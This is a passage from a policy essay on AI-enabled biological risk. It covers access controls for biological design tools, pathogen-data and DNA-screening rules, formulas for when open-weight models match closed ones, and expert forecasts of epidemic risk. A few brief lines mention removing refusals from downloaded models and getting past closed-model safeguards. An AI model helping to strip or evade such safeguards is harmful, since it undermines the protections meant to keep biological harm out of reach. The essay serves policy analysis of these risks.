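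Filtering also hinders medical research, because a model that can't help an attacker with an emerging virus can't help vaccine researchers understand how it behaves. Chatbot developers face a milder tradeoff. Marshall and colleagues recommend that they remove the most dangerous material from their training data, which would be a tiny part of what a chatbot learns about biology.

### Checking who uses a tool

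Managed access means giving a tool only to people whose identity or purpose someone has checked. Carter and Butchello propose sorting tools into four risk levels, based mainly on their potential for misuse. A tool may belong at a higher level if its makers trained it on newly generated experimental data, it can produce working designs very unlike anything in nature, or it works across many kinds of organism.

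| Risk level | Who may download the whole tool | Who may use it as a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identified people with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identified people with a reason to use the tool | Identified people with a relevant affiliation |
| 4 (high) | Identified people with a specific project that needs the tool | Identified people with a reason to use the tool |

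An institutional email address may be enough to show an affiliation. For stricter checks, a developer might make a video call and look for publications, or ask for grant documents and contact a colleague who knows the project. AlphaFold 3 already limits access in roughly this way. Anyone can use a version of it through Google DeepMind's service, but only noncommercial users may download the weights.

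The rules for a hosted service are looser because its owner can watch what people do. Carter and Butchello argue that hosting can widen access, since users need less technical skill and no powerful computer of their own. This helps malicious people too, so hosting relies on oversight, rather than a lack of skill, to stop them. It is safer only if the oversight works, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many oversight methods are still underdeveloped. A few of the experts they interviewed thought that basic checks on users would also make it harder for language models to reach a hosted tool, which matters more now that AI agents can operate biological design tools.

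The experts also raised several objections:

- Cost: somebody has to pay for computers, lawyers and staff to check users. A small university group whose members often leave may not be able to keep this up.
- Fairness: tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, well-known institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.
- Openness: most journals and many funders expect researchers to publish their data and tools in full.
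- Trust: foreign scientists might be unable or unwilling to depend on a platform run by the US government. Some researchers also fear that revealing what they work on could cost them funding.

The objection about openness does not rule out access controls. *Science* published a study of DNA screening even though Microsoft and IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, release the study's sensitive data and tools only through tiered access. The other problems would ease if funders paid for shared platforms, as Carter and Butchello recommend.

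Managed access can't restrict tools people have already downloaded, and it may not restrict a new tool for long if others can copy it. Other groups copied AlphaFold 3 within months, partly because its training data was public. Managed access should therefore work best for tools that depend on data nobody else has.

### Controlling new pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the data itself, with five levels for future pathogen data. The lowest, level 0, covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The other four depend on how much a model could learn from the data about what makes viruses dangerous, first in general, then to animals, and finally to people.

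At level 1, whoever holds the data would check users and keep a record of access. Level 2 would require accredited identities, and level 3 would require approval for each use. At the top two levels, the data would stay in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system where researchers run their programs and can take out only checked results. Scientists in England already study health records this way through OpenSAFELY.

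Congress would have to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would apply to privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. The proposal also includes exemptions for data on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because sharing it quickly can save lives.

The main argument for controlling access to data is that data is the scarcest ingredient of most biological design tools. These controls might also make open models safer to publish, because it would be harder to restore abilities that the developers had filtered out.

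But the levels assume that a model needs data closely related to the dangerous ability. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. Some models already use ordinary sequences alone to predict how well viruses will survive and reproduce. Many such sequences are already public, so if large models can learn enough from them, controls on new data will achieve much less.

Controls on data also face practical objections. Secure systems with enough computing power to train AI models are expensive, so small laboratories would need public money or a shared platform. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health have sometimes taken months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seemed arbitrary. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, since data published in one country is available everywhere.

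### Screening DNA orders

Synthesis screening comes later, when a supplier checks the customer and the sequence before making any DNA. It works the same way whether the customer used a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

Screening DNA orders probably works better against the danger people associate with chatbots, that a novice will try to make something already known, because a supplier can compare the order with known dangerous sequences. A biological design tool may produce a sequence unlike any on such a list. For this reason, NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* recommends that the government also test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

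The White House issued a new screening policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. It replaces a 2024 framework and takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Under the policy, benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

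A violation can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years without federal money. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution.

However, the policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI notes that suppliers with both federal and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but they are not required to. The chatbots-first argument is largely about novices acting alone, who are very unlikely to hold a federal grant. The policy applies most strictly to university scientists, many of whom already work under some supervision. A future president could also revise it, and NIST's role depends on funding.

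Only Congress can extend the requirement to the whole American market. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would do so, but neither had become law by 12 November 2026. NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027.

A screening law has better prospects than most AI legislation because large synthesis companies want one. Companies that screen carefully now compete with others that save money by not screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also describes rare agreement between the political parties that screening is a matter of national security. She lists obstacles including gridlock in Congress and the risk that the industry will gain too much influence over its own rules.

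American law does not reach every supplier. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own screening measures. Hopkins thinks US rules could spread further through trade than through diplomacy, if foreign suppliers had to screen their orders to sell to American customers.

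## What the rates of spread imply for the timing of risk

If open-weight models follow closed ones by four to seven months, by the end of 2025 anyone could download a model comparable to the first that developers released with heightened biological safeguards. Open models had matched those first models in general ability by then, though perhaps not in biology. Nobody has publicly reported a biological attack that resulted from the release of these open models. Dates like these mark when a risk could first begin and show how much time governments have to prepare.

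### Two formulas for the earliest date

On the chatbot route, the earliest date at which a new ability could lead to harm is

*C* + *L* + *P*.

*C* is the date when a closed model first has the ability, *L* is the open-weight lag, and *P* is the time someone then needs to do the physical work. From *C* + *L* onward, people can download a model with the same ability and cheaply remove its refusals.

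On the route through biological design tools (BDTs), the earliest date is

max(*R*, *U*) + *P*.

*R* is the date when developers release a capable tool, *U* is the date when people without specialist training can operate such tools, and "max" means the later of the two. For specialists, *U* doesn't matter, so the date is *R* + *P*.

If a protein-design tool was published in 2022, specialists could use it that year. In early 2026, Lee and colleagues found that AI agents could handle the basic operation of such tools, and that open-weight models did about as well as closed ones. If basic operation is enough, *U* is early 2026 at the latest, so non-specialists had to wait about four years. Publishing the tool in 2020 or 2024 would not have changed when they could use it. If non-specialists must also recognise a bad design, no test has yet shown that *U* has arrived.

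Once *U* has passed, *R* is the later date. Non-specialists could then use a tool published in 2028 on the day it came out.

Both formulas simplify a good deal. The chatbot formula assumes that a closed model's safeguards hold until an open model catches up. If someone gets past them or steals the weights, the date moves earlier, possibly to *C*. Treating physical work as a delay also overestimates beginners, many of whom would never manage it.

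### The models of mid-2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that the company's previous model, released in February, had not needed the stricter safeguards. Four months after Claude Opus 4's release is 22 September 2025, and seven months after is 22 December. For OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, released in July, the corresponding months are November 2025 and February 2026.

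Epoch AI's index of general ability allows a rough check. The table also includes two other OpenAI models from about the same time. An open model counts as having caught up with an OpenAI model when it scores higher.

| Closed model | Score | Release | Plus four months | Plus seven months | Open model that passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.3 | 16 April 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 (9 months) |
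| Claude Opus 4 | 143.4 | 22 May 2025 | September 2025 | December 2025 | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 (2 months) |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 (8 months) |

The open model Qwen3-235B passed Opus 4 before either predicted date, while o3 and GPT-5 stayed ahead of open models for more than seven months. The scores are uncertain enough that Qwen3-235B may not have been better than Opus 4. Still, o3 and Opus 4 came out five weeks apart, and o3 stayed ahead more than four times as long. An average lag is therefore a poor guide to when open models will match any particular closed one.

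The timing is less clear in biology. If Opus 4's partial results on the molecular biology test count, open models took fourteen months to match it, although one had outscored the typical expert by August 2025. The open models of late 2025 also performed poorly as agents, and in SecureBio's ABLE test they often stopped before using a tool.

Even an open model that perfectly matched Opus 4 would have been weak evidence of danger, because Anthropic added Opus 4's safeguards as a precaution. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained that the company was not claiming to know that Opus 4 was risky. The large laboratory trial used chatbots of the same generation with their biology filters off, much as an open equivalent would work, and found no significant benefit for beginners.

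Fable 5 gives a firmer starting point, because Anthropic's tests found that it could significantly help a malicious user. It was available by August 2026, so an open equivalent would arrive by December 2026 if the lag is four months, or by March 2027 if it is seven. If that finding is right and the lag for biology is near the average, these dates matter more than the one in 2025.

### Which term moves the date most

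Changing the lag from four months to seven moves the date by only three months, but changing which ability counts as dangerous can move it much further. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024, did better than 53% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 75th percentile, o1 the 89th, and o3, from April 2025, the 95th. Someone worried about models that match typical expert virologists would start counting the lag eleven months earlier than someone worried about models that outperform nearly all of them.

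| Term | Two defensible assumptions | Difference in the date |
|---|---|---|
| *C*: level of ability | Better than half of virologists, or better than nearly all | 11 months |
| *C*: strength of evidence | Developer cannot rule out help (Opus 4), or reports significant help (Fable 5) | Up to 15 months |
| *L*: open-weight lag | Four months, or seven | 3 months |
| *L*: allowing for the poor data on biology | Two months, or ten | 8 months |
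| *R*: release of a BDT | Earlier or later, while only specialists can use it | None for non-specialists |
| *U*: use by non-specialists | Running the tool is enough, or the user must also judge its output | Unknown, possibly years |
| *P*: physical work | Trained person with a laboratory, or beginner without one | Possibly years |

Researchers can measure the lag on general ability to within some months, but nobody can say to within several years when a beginner with an agent could judge a biological design tool's output or do the laboratory work. More precise estimates of the lag would therefore barely narrow the range of likely dates for beginners, while a new laboratory trial could narrow it a great deal.

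For trained people, *P* is much smaller and *U* drops out, so the dates depend mainly on *C*, *L* and *R*. Many tools are already public, so the BDT date for specialists has already passed, though what specialists can do with those tools is a separate question. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* identifies lower barriers to misuse as the most immediate risk and AI-assisted pathogen design as the gravest in the long term. This broadly fits the formulas if the people facing lower barriers are novices with chatbots. But the Belfer Center also counts some design work as a near-term concern, and it thinks physical obstacles are weakening, which would shrink *P* for everyone.

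### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why an ability spreads even while the leading developers stay ahead. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets for an investment of *i* dollars as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

The inner function, *f*ₕ, converts dollars into computing operations, and better chips improve it. The outer function, *f*ₐ, converts operations into performance, and better algorithms improve that. Progress in either has two results:

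- Access effect: a fixed level of performance costs less. Training a program to label images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- Performance effect: a fixed budget buys more performance.

If a rich company, a mid-sized one and a hobbyist each have a constant budget, the rich company is the first to train a model with some new ability. A few years later the mid-sized company can afford to train one too, and eventually so can the hobbyist. By then the rich company has a much better model, so it keeps its lead even though the original ability is widespread.

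This means that if every company stopped publishing weights, *L* would still be finite, because a less wealthy developer could eventually afford to train an equivalent model. Publishing weights shortens *L* because users get a finished model without paying to train one.

The lag can also shrink when an ability reaches a ceiling, because leaders can't improve much more and followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Open models could likewise become as useful as closed ones for advice on routine laboratory problems, while remaining well behind in harder research.

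BDTs fit this account badly, as Pilz and colleagues recognise in a footnote. AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. If a university can afford to train the first version of a tool, a rich company doesn't have to build it first, and nobody has to wait for the price to fall. Pilz and colleagues expected most of the dangerous abilities to appear first in large general models, so they recommended close oversight of the biggest buyers of computing power. That oversight would give governments no warning of abilities that appear first in a BDT.

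### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the wait between *C* and *C* + *L* an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what malicious actors will soon be able to do and can build defences. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments should concentrate on using this period well, since they cannot keep a given ability out of reach for ever.

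Toner's argument depends on the difference between tracking the best models and restricting a fixed ability. A government can track the best models by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters, but to stop everyone from reaching a fixed level of ability, it has to watch more people each year, because the price of reaching that level keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and anyone with a large enough plot of land would be under scrutiny.

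The defences she has in mind for biology include synthesis screening, vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She says she isn't a biosecurity expert and offers these only as a sketch. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of measure adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion. A stock of masks doesn't change any date in the formulas, but it reduces the damage afterwards. Screening can also lengthen *P*, because it makes materials harder to get.

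Better AI may help less in defending against biological misuse than it does in computer security. A company with the strongest model can use it to find and fix software flaws before others find them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology, even a very capable protein model may not make it easy to find a cure for something that a weaker model helped to make.

Four to seven months is also much less time than governments take to act. In October 2023 President Biden ordered federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen, starting in April 2025. President Trump rescinded that order and called for a new framework, but Transformer reported in early 2026 that the deadline for the framework had passed without one and that no American buyer or supplier was under any obligation. NSTM-6, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, will not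 take full effect until October 2027, four years after Biden's order.

A buffer that begins when a closed model comes out is therefore too short for even a fairly simple rule. Toner proposes to lengthen it by modestly delaying the release of open equivalents and by using good forecasts, so that work on defences could start before the first model had the ability. In 2025 she thought the forecast was already clear for models that help novices make known pathogens. If so, the United States used little of its first buffer to put screening in place.

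Governments that act too early on forecasts may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Screening and disease monitoring are among the safer choices, since they would also be useful against natural outbreaks or attackers working without AI.

Toner acknowledges that the plan could fail. The buffer may be too short, the defences may be too hard to build, or somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much more capable. Such a technique would also undermine the formulas, which assume that an open model's abilities are fixed on its release day. This could plausibly happen with the weak open agents in ABLE, since a small improvement in their persistence might reveal biology skills they already had.

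### Whether open BDTs leave any buffer

If developers publish a biological design tool in full as soon as they finish it, specialists can use it immediately, so there is no buffer. Google DeepMind held back AlphaFold 3, but that left a buffer of only about six months before Boltz-1 was released.

For everyone else, the time between *R* and *U* has acted as a buffer. In the example of the 2022 tool, it lasted about four years, far longer than for chatbots. But nobody planned this buffer or knew how long it would last, few people used it to prepare, and tools published after *U* will not have one.

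Developers could gain some time by letting reviewers examine a tool before publication, though a few weeks would not be enough to build defences. New data might give more warning than new models, because a large set of laboratory measurements can take years to collect and its funders know about it from the start. If the funders asked early what a model could learn from the data, governments might have years to prepare. This would help only with abilities that need new data, and some may not need it.

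### What forecasters expected

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the best-known early forecast to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes a six-month study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts tested whether language models could supply the hard-to-find knowledge needed to cause biological harm. The models of the time filled in some steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from the pace of progress, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years unless developers and governments put suitable safeguards in place.

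His forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026. He was nearly right about when developers would become seriously concerned. Anthropic tightened its safeguards 22 months after the testimony, and other developers did the same later in 2025. But his forecast looks too strong about what the models can do. Plans that experts made with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 still had several critical failures each, and no trial has shown that a chatbot can take a beginner through the laboratory work.

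His condition also makes the forecast hard to assess, because closed models have safeguards, so an absence of attacks can't show that he was wrong. He also warned that malicious people could repurpose open-source models if powerful enough ones became available. Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge, since it made the forecast and produced much of the evidence on whether it came true.

Independent experts expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting. Most participants predicted that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that o3, released in April 2025, had already done so.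 Experts whose forecasts are five years too late for an ability that already exists can't be relied on to start an adaptation buffer early.

The same experts put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. They thought it would rise to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a test. AI has since done so, but when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people after August 2025, using a slightly broader definition of the outbreak, the median was again 0.3%. Those 77 people were not all the same kind of expert, which may explain part of the gap between 0.3% and 1.5%. The test also probably turned out to be easier for AI than the work it was meant to represent.

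The 77 forecasters had expected beginners with chatbots to do far better in the laboratory than they did. After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. So experts underestimated how well chatbots would score on tests but overestimated how much they would help in a laboratory. Forecasts based on test scores alone may therefore predict dangerous abilities too early, even when AI systems reach those scores sooner than expected.

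Forecasters also disagree about the risk itself. A quarter of the 77 originally put it at 0.005% a year or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

In the first survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. That estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the original figure, if frontier models had to be closed and resistant to manipulation and major economies required synthesis screening. The institute presents this as encouraging, but the world does not meet those conditions. Companies publish the weights of strong models that are only months behind the frontier, and Congress has not yet passed a screening law for the whole American market.

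In August 2026 Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Her view can be consistent with Anthropic's claim about Fable 5, because a model can give someone significant help with part of the work and still leave them unable to carry out a large attack.

### A date is not a probability

The formulas give the first date on which someone could cause harm, but not the chance that anyone will, which also depends on whether anyone able to cause harm wants to. David Manheim, who runs a nonprofit that studies large-scale risks, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism".

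In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) treats ability and intent separately and considers only people who act alone or in very small groups and try to start an epidemic. He multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the share who would try in a given year, and then by the chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic. He estimates that about 89,000 people could make a virus today. In his main scenario, AI enables another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to do so, and also helps with planning.

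| | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who could | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the annual chance rises only about sevenfold, because most of those added lack advanced training in biology and Righetti thinks such people are less likely to try. He assumes that each year about one in three million people with laboratory doctorates in biology would make an attempt, and one in 33 million people with other science degrees. The earlier illustration used a rate between these, one in ten million.

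These figures show that knowing when an AI becomes widely available is little help in predicting the risk that follows. If the AI in Righetti's scenario became available to everyone tomorrow, a 1% annual chance of such an epidemic would mean about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of at least one within ten years. At the ends of his range, the ten-year chance would be 1.5% or 75%. At 1% a year, a decade without an attack would be the most likely outcome, so it would not show that the ability had been harmless.

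Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate was somewhat lower, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because they were filling in the same model and had little more data than he did.

Intent is the hardest part to estimate. Righetti gives three reasons to think it is very rare. Most terrorists care more about drawing attention to a cause than about killing as many people as possible, an epidemic would also kill their own supporters, and they tend to choose methods that others have used successfully. But a few extremist ideologies favour mass death, and someone acting alone has fewer allies to worry about.

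The public record may also miss most attempts. For one toxin, the record contains about one incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year probably intend to use the toxin. If the record for epidemic weapons is equally incomplete, risk estimates based on it could be far too low.

Intent also changes while abilities spread. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and a widely reported attack can inspire imitators. Greater ability may also encourage people to try. In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the rate of attempts among people without laboratory doctorates, reasoning that a project looks more attractive when it is more likely to succeed. According to Axios, RAND similarly argues in its report that good public health preparation could deter attackers,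 because an attack that doctors can quickly contain is less worth attempting.

Righetti expects further research to reduce uncertainty about intent less than uncertainty about laboratory skill. Government agencies with private information about foiled or abandoned plots may be able to estimate intent more accurately.
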